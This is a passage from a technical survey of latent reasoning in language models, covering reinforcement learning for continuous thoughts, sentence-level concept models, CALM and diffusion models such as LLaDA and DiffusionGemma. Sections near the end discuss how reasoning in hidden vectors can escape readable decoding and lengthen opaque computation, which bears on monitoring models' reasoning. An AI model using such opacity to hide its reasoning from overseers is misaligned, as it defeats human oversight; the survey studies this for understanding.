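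The four solutions have to differ, because if all are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Why a continuous thought has no probability to raise

Coconut computes its thoughts from the question without randomness. If it attempts the cafeteria problem four times, it produces the same thoughts each time, and only the answer, written in ordinary tokens, can vary. Reinforcement learning therefore has no better and worse thoughts to compare, and no $\log \pi$ of a thought to raise.

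Reward can still reach the thoughts indirectly, because the gradient can flow from the answer tokens back through every thought that led to them. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* that this would work in principle but requires backpropagating through the whole chain, which limited Coconut to about six thoughts. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) keeps feeding back real hidden states but applies GRPO's probability calculations only where the model writes text. Kshirsagar (2026) reports in *The Weight of Silence* that an earlier attempt to apply GRPO directly to a Coconut-style model brought no improvement over supervised training.

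Randomness inside the network can provide the missing variety. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) uses dropout to switch off a different random set of parts of the network for each attempt. This slightly raised a Coconut model's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K, from 27.3% to 29.0%.

### Adding noise to the vectors

Butt and colleagues add the randomness to the vectors themselves. Like Soft Thinking, their method feeds back a mix of token embeddings, but with random noise on top:

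$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \sigma \epsilon_t, \qquad h_t = p_{t-1}E, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ is the model's list of probabilities for the next token, $E$ the table of embeddings and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. Each attempt now takes a different path, and because the noise follows a known distribution, every noisy vector has a likelihood:

$$\log \pi(\tilde{h}_t \mid \tilde{h}_{<t}) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left\|\tilde{h}_t - h_t\right\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

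For example, suppose the vector is a single number, the mix is 1.0, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the noise moves the result to 1.3. The log-likelihood is −0.18 plus the constant. If this attempt is better than average, training changes the weights so that the mix moves towards 1.3. Once the mix reaches 1.1, the log-likelihood has risen to −0.08 plus the same constant.

The software can record the noisy vectors during an attempt and then treat them as fixed inputs, so the training pass can process them all at once, as it does with text. This let Butt and colleagues train with up to 512 continuous steps.

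They trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem. "Soft" training spread the weight across several tokens, while "fuzzy" training put nearly all of it on one, so the input was close to an ordinary embedding plus noise. Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt that always chose the most probable token, followed by the percentage solved at least once in 32 randomly sampled attempts. All the models wrote ordinary tokens during these tests.

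| Model, training data and test | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K, tested on GSM8K | 71.4 / 96.8 | 75.9 / 94.1 | 76.7 / 97.4 | 77.2 / 97.9 |
| Llama 3B, MATH, tested on MATH-500 | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K, tested on MATH-500 | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH, tested on MATH-500 | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |

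Single-attempt accuracy was mostly similar for the three kinds of training, although soft training was more than four points behind in two of these rows. The third row is unusual because ordinary training on GSM8K made the 8B model much worse at other mathematics. With 32 attempts, noisy training usually did better than ordinary training. For the Llama models, this was largely because noisy training preserved the variety of solutions the model started with, while ordinary training reduced it.

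Fuzzy training did about as well as soft training, which suggests that the noise matters more than mixing several tokens. All the trained models generally did best when tested with ordinary tokens. Butt and colleagues therefore found a promising way to train models that reason in text, but little evidence that these models reason better in vectors.

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) argues that Gaussian noise almost always produces a vector that no mix of a few tokens could produce, so it adds noise to the token scores before mixing. This noise follows a Gumbel distribution because picking the token with the highest noisy score is then equivalent to ordinary sampling. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) finds that such noise can make training unstable when unconstrained, and *DLaR* (2026) adds less of it when the model is confident and more when it is not.

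*Multiplex Thinking* (2026) needs no artificial noise. At each step the model samples $K$ tokens independently and merges them into one vector $c$, which has the log-probability

$$\log \pi(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi(\text{token}_k)$$

If the model samples two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the merged step has a probability of 0.24.

All of these methods use mixes of known tokens. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) allows more general vectors by training part of the model to define an exact probability distribution over them. On programming benchmarks, it reports higher pass rates than written reasoning, with much less computation for the intermediate steps. But the model first learns its continuous thoughts from written chains-of-thought, so reinforcement learning doesn't remove the need for them.

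### Combining vectors with sampled tokens

Another way around the problem is to keep sampling tokens and let the vectors travel alongside them. In hybrid reasoning policy optimisation (HRPO), which Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, the next input during reasoning is

$$\text{input} = a \odot u + \sqrt{1-a^2} \odot g \odot v$$

where $u$ is the embedding of the sampled token and $v$ is a mix of embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. The learned gates $a$ and $g$ contain values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. Training starts with $a$ close to 1, so that the input is almost an ordinary token. The vector's share grows quickly as $a$ falls. At 0.99, the square root is already 0.14, and at 0.95 it is 0.31.

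The sampled tokens provide both the variety and the probabilities. HRPO uses almost the same gradient as above, with the earlier vectors $H$ added to the context:

$$A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}, H_{i,<t})$$

The vectors don't need their own likelihood. But they depend on the model's weights, so they become outdated as soon as the weights change, and each attempt can be used for only one update.

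Yue and colleagues tested HRPO on Qwen2.5 models with one answer per question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five sets of factual questions and five sets of mathematics and science questions. The models received Wikipedia passages for the factual questions. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward.

| Model and questions | PPO | GRPO | HRPO |
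|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, factual | 30.7 | 26.1 | 33.7 |
| 3B, factual | 35.1 | 36.7 | 38.0 |
| 1.5B, mathematics and science | 60.0 | 60.7 | 61.7 |
| 3B, mathematics and science | 68.2 | 69.1 | 70.0 |

The HRPO scores for the 1.5B model are somewhat too favourable, because they match the best of three gate settings on each dataset. With a single setting across all datasets, HRPO averaged 32.4% to 32.9% on factual questions, still ahead of PPO, and 60.8% to 61.4% on mathematics and science, barely above GRPO.

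The sampled token was essential. When Yue and colleagues fed back raw hidden states alone, the 1.5B model wrote nonsense and earned no reward. With the mix of embeddings alone, it learned normally for a few hundred steps before its rewards collapsed.

### Rewarding the loops

Looped models still sample a token after the last loop, so they don't have the problem of missing probabilities. Even so, reinforcement learning on about 17,000 problems did not improve Ouro. Fixing the loop count at four didn't help, so variable depth can't be the whole explanation. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suspect that models this small had little left to gain after supervised training on 8.3 million examples.

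Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the way GRPO assigns credit. Ouro can predict a token after every loop, but GRPO directly rewards only the prediction after the last. Their method, RLTT, replaces that one log-probability with a weighted sum:

$$\log P^{(4)}(y_t) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{l=1}^{4} \omega_l \log P^{(l)}(y_t)$$

The weights $\omega_l$ add up to one and come from Ouro's exit gate. If the token "9" in a correct solution has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 after the four loops, RLTT raises all four probabilities directly, which encourages the model to reach the right token in fewer loops.

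On five mathematics benchmarks, the 1.4B Ouro model averaged 39.6% before this training, 41.7% after GRPO and 46.0% after RLTT. The corresponding averages for the 2.6B model were 38.8%, 42.5% and 51.2%. However, the tests limited each answer to 3,072 tokens, which was too few for many solutions. The 1.4B model solved only 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems before training, whereas Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported 65.0% for the same model. RLTT made the written solutions shorter, and Williams and Tureci attribute most of its advantage to finishing within the limit.

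*Beyond the Last Loop* (Zhang, 2026) reports a quite different result with a higher token limit. It allowed 16,384 tokens and averaged eight attempts per problem on a similar set of benchmarks. The 1.4B model scored 61.2% before training, 62.3% after GRPO and 50.2% after RLTT. After RLTT, the entropy of the first loop's predictions had fallen to 23% of its original value. Williams and Tureci also saw entropy fall after the last loop, but interpreted the drop as justified confidence. The two experiments used different training problems, so the token limit may not be the only reason their results differ.

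Zhang's own method, ELGO, adds a second training signal to GRPO. It compares the first and last loops of a frozen copy of the model and extrapolates the change between them:

$$\log \pi_T = 1.5 \log P^{(4)} - 0.5 \log P^{(1)} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If two tokens start at 50% each and reach 60% and 40% after the fourth loop, the extrapolated values are about 65% and 35%. ELGO trains the last loop towards these values and replaces the frozen copy whenever the model has caught up with it. This brought the average to 64.2%. The lead over GRPO is small and rests on one training run for each method. On AIME 2024, it is equivalent to one more problem out of 30.

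*LoopRPT* (2026) rewards individual loops on hard-to-predict tokens during further pre-training, and trains the exit gate at the same time. *ScaleRLT* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on looped models takes a lot of compute because most of it goes to generating attempts, and looping makes this step unusually compute-intensive.

### Whether reward makes latent reasoning longer

DeepSeek's R1 model wrote longer reasoning as its reinforcement learning progressed. No published language-model run appears to have lengthened latent reasoning in the same way through reward alone. RLTT and ELGO always use four loops, and Butt and colleagues cap the number of steps. In HRPO, the vectors' share of the input rose steadily during training, but the written reasoning eventually got shorter. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the number of latent steps, but the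 aim is to avoid unnecessary ones.

The nearest examples come from models that control actions. In *Latent Memory Palace* (2026), the average number of latent steps first fell and then rose during training, which the paper compares to R1. But this model learned to reconstruct given actions, so outcome reward did not cause this change. *Looped Actor* (2026) loops until its choice of action stops changing and uses more loops when a task requires harder planning. But it carries no internal reasoning from one action to the next.

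Longer latent reasoning may not yet be worth rewarding. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) finds that the benefit of additional latent steps tapers off and that some late steps change a correct answer to a wrong one. A reward for correct answers would encourage more steps only if they made correct answers more likely.

### What a reward for answers requires of hidden states

A reward that depends only on the answer doesn't require the hidden states to resemble written steps, or even to contain the reasoning. For example, Kshirsagar trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to replace written explanations of chess moves with continuous thoughts, then applied GRPO with a reward for good legal moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%, but the model chose the best move no more often than before.

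Kshirsagar then replaced the thoughts with a fixed vector or random noise, and the model played about as well as before. Removing the thoughts made its play slightly worse. Only all-zero vectors did severe damage, cutting the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it. The reward had improved the model's play without making it depend on the content of the thoughts. These results come from one model in one domain, and other models may use their thoughts more.

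Rewarding only answers doesn't guarantee clear or honest written reasoning either. But written reasoning begins as ordinary language, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model's token probabilities close to those it had before reinforcement learning. In RLTT, this penalty applies only to the predictions after the last loop. In HRPO, the original model's probabilities come from the tokens alone, without the vectors. In both, the hidden states can change freely as long as the token probabilities stay similar.

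Developers can reward the states more directly. Williams and Tureci describe an earlier method, LSRL, that decodes Huginn's intermediate states into text and has another language model grade them. LSRL improved Huginn's GSM8K score by 4.27%. The grader may not be necessary, since *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) finds that the states behind correct and incorrect answers differ.

*LanteRn* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images partly in vectors, adds a reward for using the required format. Without this reward, the model might stop using latent steps and reason only in text. The reward ensures that the model produces a block of vectors, regardless of what the vectors contain.

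## Models that predict sentences or groups of tokens as vectors

Some designs make each vector stand for a particular piece of text, such as a sentence or a group of four tokens. Any document then supplies correct vectors to train on, whereas Coconut has no examples of good continuous thoughts to learn from. A decoder can also turn the model's predicted vectors back into words.

### Meta's Large Concept Model

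*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of models from Meta that generate text one "concept" at a time, which in practice means one sentence at a time.

Software first cuts the text into sentences and breaks up very long ones. An encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A transformer reads these vectors and predicts the next one, and SONAR's decoder converts the prediction to text. The encoder and decoder stay fixed while the transformer is trained. The transformer would read the cafeteria problem as two vectors, while an ordinary language model would read it as about two dozen tokens.

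*SONAR* (2023) introduced an encoder and decoder trained mainly on translation. The encoder compresses a sentence into a single vector, and the decoder uses that vector to produce the sentence in another language. Sentences with the same meaning therefore get similar vectors whatever their language. SONAR covers 200 languages in text, so the same predicted vectors can be decoded into French or Swahili without rerunning the transformer that predicted them.

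Barrault and colleagues marked the end of every training document with the sentence "End of text." instead of a special token. The model stops when its predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector for that sentence or with its previous prediction.

### Why plain regression fails

The simplest way to train such a model is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted vector $\hat{x}$ and the true one $x$:

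$$\text{loss} = \|\hat{x} - x\|^2$$

Suppose that after the cafeteria problem, half of the training documents continue with "After lunch, 3 apples are left" and half with "The answer is 9". For simplicity, let their vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model that always predicts the first sentence has a loss of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. A model that predicts the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), always has a loss of 0.5. Training therefore favours the midpoint, although it may not correspond to any sensible sentence.

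An ordinary language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and picks one. A model that predicts vectors cannot list a probability for each possible vector, because there are infinitely many.

Barrault and colleagues turned to diffusion, a procedure that starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In training, they blend the true next vector $x^0$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^t = \alpha_t x^0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad \alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$$

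The transformer receives this blend along with the earlier sentences and learns to predict $x^0$. To write a new sentence, it starts from pure noise and denoises it in 40 steps.

Each step still minimises squared error, so the best prediction is still an average, but the average now depends on how well each sentence fits the noisy vector. If $\alpha_t^2$ is 0.5 and the noisy vector is (0.6, 0.3), the first sentence has a probability of 60% and the best prediction is (0.60, 0.40). If the noisy vector has moved to (0.8, 0.2) by the time $\alpha_t^2$ reaches 0.9, the probability is 99.7% and the prediction is almost (1, 0). Different starting noise could have led to the other sentence.

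The table compares versions with about 1.6 billion parameters. The first three columns come from predicting the next sentence in web text. "Fit with context" is how much the ten preceding sentences raise the log-probability GPT-2 gives each token of the predicted sentence. The last column gives ratings of whole stories, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Distance from the true vector | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Fit with context | Story coherence |
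|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.204 | 0.261 | −0.105 | 0.482 |
| Diffusion, one network | 0.279 | 0.273 | 1.110 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 0.265 | 0.261 | 1.134 | 0.938 |
| Small Llama (predicts tokens) | – | – | – | 0.984 |

Regression is trained to match the true vector and gets closest to it, but its sentences are almost unrelated to the preceding text. Both diffusion versions produce sentences that fit that text far better. In the version with two networks, 5 layers process the context and 13 others run at every denoising step. Barrault and colleagues also tried building each vector from 64 successive choices among 8,192 fixed vectors, but this produced less coherent stories than diffusion.

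### What the Large Concept Model delivered

The small Llama in the last row, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on the same data, beat every version of the Large Concept Model on these stories. It also had the highest overlap with the reference stories (34.9, against 33.6 for the best diffusion version).

Barrault and colleagues then trained a version with 7 billion parameters on about 2.7 trillion tokens. They tested it on summarisation and on expanding a summary into a longer text, tasks that reveal little about multi-step reasoning. The comparison included Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, according to InfoQ (2025). The model's clearest success was in handling many languages without specific training for them, and Barrault and colleagues report that it outperformed existing models of the same size at this.

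Working with sentences also shortens the sequence, which reduces computation on long texts. Barrault and colleagues calculate that the model's theoretical computation, including encoding and decoding, grows much more slowly with text length than that of Llama 2 7B. But when sentences have fewer than about ten tokens, Llama 2 7B needs less computation, because the sentence model runs 40 denoising steps even for a few words.

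The diffusion versions also tend to repeat themselves. Their predicted vectors were about twice as similar to an earlier sentence as the true next sentence was.

A more basic weakness is that a small change to a SONAR vector can greatly change the sentence decoded from it. Barrault and colleagues retrained the decoder on vectors with added noise, which helped it reproduce sentences more accurately. On web text, its score for matching the original wording rose from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100.

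### Four tokens at a time

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the fragile vectors and the slow denoising. Its model, CALM, from Tencent's WeChat AI group, predicts four tokens at a time.

An autoencoder, a pair of small networks that compress and restore data, packs the four tokens into one vector. A vector of ten numbers is enough to recover over 99.9% of the tokens. But with such a compact code, a slight error in the vector the language model predicts can produce four unrelated tokens. Shao and colleagues therefore use 128 numbers and train the autoencoder with noise, so that similar vectors decode to the same text. The decoder still recovers over 99.9% of tokens with random noise of standard deviation about 0.3 added to every number.

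To predict a vector, CALM's transformer passes its hidden state to a small "generative head", which combines it with random noise and outputs a vector in a single step. New noise gives a new sample, but the model never calculates how probable a sample is. Shao and colleagues therefore train it with an "energy loss" that requires only samples:

$$\text{loss} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x - y\| - \mathbb{E}\,\|x' - x''\|$$

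Here $y$ is the true vector, and $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ are independent samples from the model. The first term rewards samples close to $y$, and the second rewards variety among samples.

With the two equally likely sentences from before, a model that always outputs the midpoint has a loss of 1.41, as does a model that always outputs the first sentence. A model that outputs each sentence half the time also has a first term of 1.41, but its samples are on average 0.71 apart, which reduces its loss to 0.71. The energy loss is lowest when the model's samples have the same distribution as the data.

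Researchers usually score language models by the probability they give to real text, which CALM cannot provide. Shao and colleagues replace this with BrierLM, based on a score for weather forecasts:

$$\text{Brier}(P, y) = 2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2$$

Two samples from the model are enough to estimate the Brier score. The estimate gains a point for each sample that matches the true text and loses a point if the two samples match each other. BrierLM combines the scores for runs of one to four tokens into a single score with a maximum of 100. In ordinary transformers, BrierLM tracked the usual error measure closely, with a correlation of −0.966, which is negative because a better model has a higher BrierLM score and a lower error.

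| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per generated token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Transformer | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Transformer | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

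Shao and colleagues highlight that the smallest CALM needs 44% less compute to train and 34% less to run than the smallest transformer, though it scores slightly lower. The reduction in training compute seems to shrink as the models get larger. Interpolating between the two larger transformers suggests that a transformer trained with as much compute as the largest CALM would score about 8.4, barely below CALM's 8.53. By the same method, a transformer that used as much compute per generated token as the largest CALM would score only about 7.5, so CALM still has a clear advantage in generation.

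CALM saves compute only by grouping tokens. With one token per vector, it uses more compute than an ordinary transformer and performs worse. Its score drops noticeably at eight tokens per vector, though Shao and colleagues think larger models might avoid this drop.

All of these tests measure how well CALM predicts text, not how well it reasons. Training CALM with reinforcement learning would also require new methods, because the model cannot directly compute the log-probability of its samples.

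### Successors

*SONAR-LLM* (2025) keeps SONAR's sentence vectors but returns to training on token probabilities. The model predicts a vector, the fixed SONAR decoder turns it into token probabilities, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the actual next sentence. This avoids both the squared-distance loss and the denoising steps. The experiments cover only English, and the paper claims no fundamentally new abilities over existing language models.

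The encoder has improved too. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) reduces the error rate for matching a Standard Arabic sentence with its English translation from 6.8% to 2.4%, but better matching across languages doesn't necessarily make the next vector easier to predict.

*Dynamic Large Concept Models* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns where to divide text, so that it can use less computation on predictable phrases. The ByteDance model forms "concepts" of varying length, four tokens on average, and moves about a third of its inference compute into a larger network that works on these concepts. It scored 2.69% higher on average across 12 benchmarks than a baseline with the same inference compute. The conference abstract gives the same gain but with about 34% less inference compute, which is hard to reconcile with equal compute. The average doesn't show whether multi-step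 reasoning improved.

*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) compares sentence prediction more directly with written reasoning. It adapts pretrained token models to reason by predicting sentence vectors, and reports performance "competitive" with written chain-of-thought while using about half the inference compute on average. The paper calls this initial evidence. This is the most promising reasoning result among these designs, but none of them has clearly matched a strong token model on hard problems with equal compute.

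### What a trained decoder makes readable

To follow a Large Concept Model's reasoning, a developer could decode each vector as the model produces it. Coconut has no comparable method because no one trained a decoder for its thoughts. But the Large Concept Model continues from the vector rather than the decoded text, so details the decoder leaves out can still affect the next sentence.

The regression model shows that a predicted vector and the sentence decoded from it can differ in meaning. Its predicted vectors were on average 0.204 from the true ones, and 0.261 after decoding and re-encoding. Barrault and colleagues explain that the decoder may shift an unusual vector towards the nearest plausible sentence. A reader would then see a normal sentence, with no sign that the vector meant something else or nothing in particular. For the diffusion versions, the distance hardly changed. This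 is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't prove that decoding preserved the vectors, because two vectors can be equally far from the true one and still be far from each other.

Making the decoder more robust could even widen this gap. A decoder that ignores noise produces the same sentence from many slightly different vectors, and a model could learn to use those differences. Ordinary next-sentence training does little to encourage this, because the target vectors all come from real sentences. Training that rewards only correct answers would not keep the vectors close to those of real sentences.

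Opaque serial depth depends heavily on whether the vectors count as readable. The diffusion version with two networks runs $5 + 13 \times 40 = 525$ layers in sequence for each sentence. Over ten sentences, the longest hidden stretch is 525 layers if each vector counts as readable, and 5,250 if not. Applying Brown-Cohen and colleagues' question-answering test to the decoded sentences could help decide which figure to use.

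The question does not arise for CALM, because it decodes each vector into four tokens and feeds only those tokens back to the transformer, so the hidden chain ends after every four tokens. Shao and colleagues chose this design because it worked better. In a smaller test model, feeding back the tokens gave a BrierLM score of 4.70, compared with 3.25 for the vector alone and 4.40 for both together. They think the vector is too compact for the transformer to unpack easily. A Large Concept Model could similarly re-encode each decoded sentence before continuing, but this would take extra computation and lose any useful detail the sentence leaves out.

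## Diffusion language models: revising a whole text in steps

The Large Concept Model uses diffusion to predict the vector for one sentence. Diffusion language models use it to write a whole passage. They draft many tokens at once and revise the draft over several steps, so later parts of the text can influence earlier ones.

### Filling in the blanks

Most of these models use masked diffusion. A standard example is LLaDA, which *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced. For each training text, the software draws a random number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and replaces that share of the tokens with blanks. The model then predicts the missing tokens from the remaining ones. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) gives the loss, in slightly different notation, as

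$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i\,\text{blank}} \log p_\theta(u_i \mid u^{\tau})\right]$$

where $u_i$ is the original token at position $i$ and $u^{\tau}$ is the text with blanks. Dividing by $\tau$ gives every text the same weight. If 3 of 12 tokens are blank, $\tau$ is 0.25 and each prediction counts four times. If 9 are blank, each counts 1.33 times. The total is 12 either way. Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the whole text. An ordinary language model can calculate that probability exactly.

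LLaDA needs the context on both sides of a blank, so every position can attend to every other. This rules out an ordinary KV cache, because a new token anywhere changes the keys and values everywhere else. Each pass must reprocess the whole text.

To answer a question, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by blanks. It predicts a token for every blank, and the software keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities. The other positions stay blank, and the process repeats until every blank is filled.

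Suppose the prompt contains the cafeteria problem and asks for the answer before the working. The model might fill 15 blanks like this:

| Pass | Draft after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | Answer : □ . 23 − 20 = □ , □ + 6 = □ |
| 2 | Answer : 27 . 23 − 20 = □ , □ + 6 = □ |
| 3 | Answer : 27 . 23 − 20 = 3 , 3 + 6 = □ |
| 4 | Answer : 27 . 23 − 20 = 3 , 3 + 6 = 9 |

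In the second pass, the model was most confident about the answer, so the software kept 27 before the draft contained the result of any step. The model later wrote the correct steps, but the answer was already fixed. The early answer could also have caused an error in the steps, since the last blank can attend to the 27 and the model might have written 3 + 6 = 27 to match.

*Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes a remedy called remasking, which turns low-confidence tokens back into blanks. If the probability of 27 fell once the equations were in place, the model could replace it with 9.

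### Random tokens and continuous vectors

DiffusionGemma, an open model that Google released in June 2026, uses random tokens where LLaDA uses blanks. As *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains, the model fills a "canvas" of up to 256 positions with tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. After each pass, the software keeps the confident predictions and puts new random tokens everywhere else. For longer outputs, the model finishes one canvas, adds it to the prompt and starts another.

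Both methods produce drafts made of tokens. Continuous diffusion removes noise from vectors, as the Large Concept Model does, but it works on the embeddings of many tokens at once. Each pass moves all the vectors a little closer to those of real tokens, and the software converts them into text only at the end. Halfway through, the vector at one position might lie between the embeddings of "3" and "4". A reader could look up the nearest token, but the next pass would continue from the vector itself, including any information the lookup left out.

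Methods that work on tokens had largely replaced continuous ones for language. But Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, describes a recent comeback.

### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

The larger version of LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. According to *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), the model was about as accurate as Llama 3 8B on 15 standard tasks. It also beat GPT-4 at completing a poem in reverse order, a task that suits a model trained to predict in both directions.

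LLaDA remained behind the best ordinary models of its size. The developers of Dream 7B took a shortcut and fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen2.5, to generate by diffusion. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) went back to training from scratch with iLLaDA, which is the same size as LLaDA but trained on 12 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* gives these scores for the base models, from the iLLaDA developers' own paper:

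| Score (%) | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | iLLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B (token by token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 70.3 | 77.2 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.4 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 41.1 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 49.7 | 57.9 | 71.3 | 63.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.4 | 57.9 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 51.1 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 63.3 |

The base models perform about equally, but among the versions trained to follow instructions, iLLaDA averaged 67.1 and Qwen2.5 77.1, with most of the difference in mathematics and code. The developers attribute the gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. They also report that iLLaDA can get stuck in loops when it reasons about harder problems. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the approach up to 100 billion parameters.

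The Californian company Inception markets its diffusion models mainly on their speed. Its early Mercury Coder Mini generated 1,109 tokens per second on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 207 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Text Generation by Diffusion*. Mercury Coder Mini scored lower than another small model, DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, on all six coding benchmarks.

Inception released Mercury 2, its first diffusion model built for reasoning, in February 2026. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that Mercury 2 took 1.7 seconds to respond in the company's own tests, while Gemini 3 Flash took 14.4 seconds.

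Mercury 3 followed in October. In *Diffusion at Scale*, Inception says the model is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, without giving a parameter count, and generates 1,068 tokens per second. It also claims that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times faster. Those are the small, fast models of their families, so the claim doesn't cover the strongest reasoning models. All these figures are Inception's own, and Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, found no published outside test as of 20 October.

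Google's line of diffusion language models began with Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model from May 2025 that performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, according to The Decoder. DiffusionGemma, which builds on that work, has 25.2 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token. Google made it by fine-tuning a Gemma 4 model with less than 10% of the tokens used to train the original (Thakoor, 2026, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*).

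DiffusionGemma is the easiest of these models to judge because it has an ordinary counterpart of the same size. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that, in Google's own tests, DiffusionGemma generated 1,107 tokens per second and the counterpart 303, but DiffusionGemma scored lower on all six quality benchmarks. It averaged about 71% on a science test and a programming test, while ordinary Gemma 4 models with 12 to 31 billion parameters scored between 75% and 83%.

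The speed comes from better use of the chip. When an ordinary model serves one user, the chip spends much of its time loading weights from memory and then uses them for a single token. DiffusionGemma uses the loaded weights for 256 positions. It settles about 20 tokens per pass, so a full canvas takes about 13 passes. Because each pass processes every position, the model does roughly 13 times as much processing per token as an ordinary model. The advantage is probably smaller on a busy server, where ordinary models can already process many users' tokens together.

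### Parallel guesses and dependent steps

Within one pass, the software samples the token for each position independently. Suppose the draft contains "□ + 6 = □", and 3 + 6 = 9 and 4 + 6 = 10 are equally likely completions. The model gives 3 and 4 a probability of 50% each in the first blank, and 9 and 10 the same in the second. If the software fills both blanks at once, half of the results will be wrong, such as 3 + 6 = 10. If it fills one blank and runs the model again, the prediction for the other blank can depend on the number already filled in.

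DiffusionGemma's sampler limits this kind of error. It sorts the positions by entropy, from the most certain to the least, and accepts the first $k$ of them, with $k$ as large as possible while

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} H_j - H_k \le 0.1$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy at position $j$ in the sorted list. The left side is an upper bound on how strongly the accepted tokens can depend on each other. In the example, each blank has an entropy of 0.69. Accepting both would give 0.69, so the sampler accepts only one. Twenty positions with an entropy of 0.005 each would give 0.095, and it could accept them all.

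The sampler can therefore settle a lot of predictable text in one pass but has to slow down when each step depends on the last. In a Collatz sequence, for example, we get the next number by halving an even number, or by tripling an odd one and adding 1. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* reports that the model couldn't guess more than one number ahead.

The small number of passes also limits how much sequential computation can go into a canvas. A 30-layer model that writes 256 tokens one by one runs 7,680 layers in sequence. DiffusionGemma also has 30 layers, but it usually stops after 12 to 16 passes, which is at most 480 layers in sequence. With 48 passes, the most that Google DeepMind's researchers used, the total is 1,440. A long calculation may therefore have to continue over several canvases, each able to build on the finished text of the one before.

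Repeated passes help when the answer is written before the reasoning. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and then give its reasoning. After the fourth pass, its top prediction was 9, which is correct only if 400 is included. Over the next three passes, it worked out the square roots of the two endpoints and changed the answer to 8.

In other cases, the model locked in a wrong answer before it finished reasoning. This was common when a correction would have changed the number of tokens and shifted the rest of the text. The researchers suggest that the model can correct itself only if it stays uncertain about the answer for long enough.

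### What the drafts reveal

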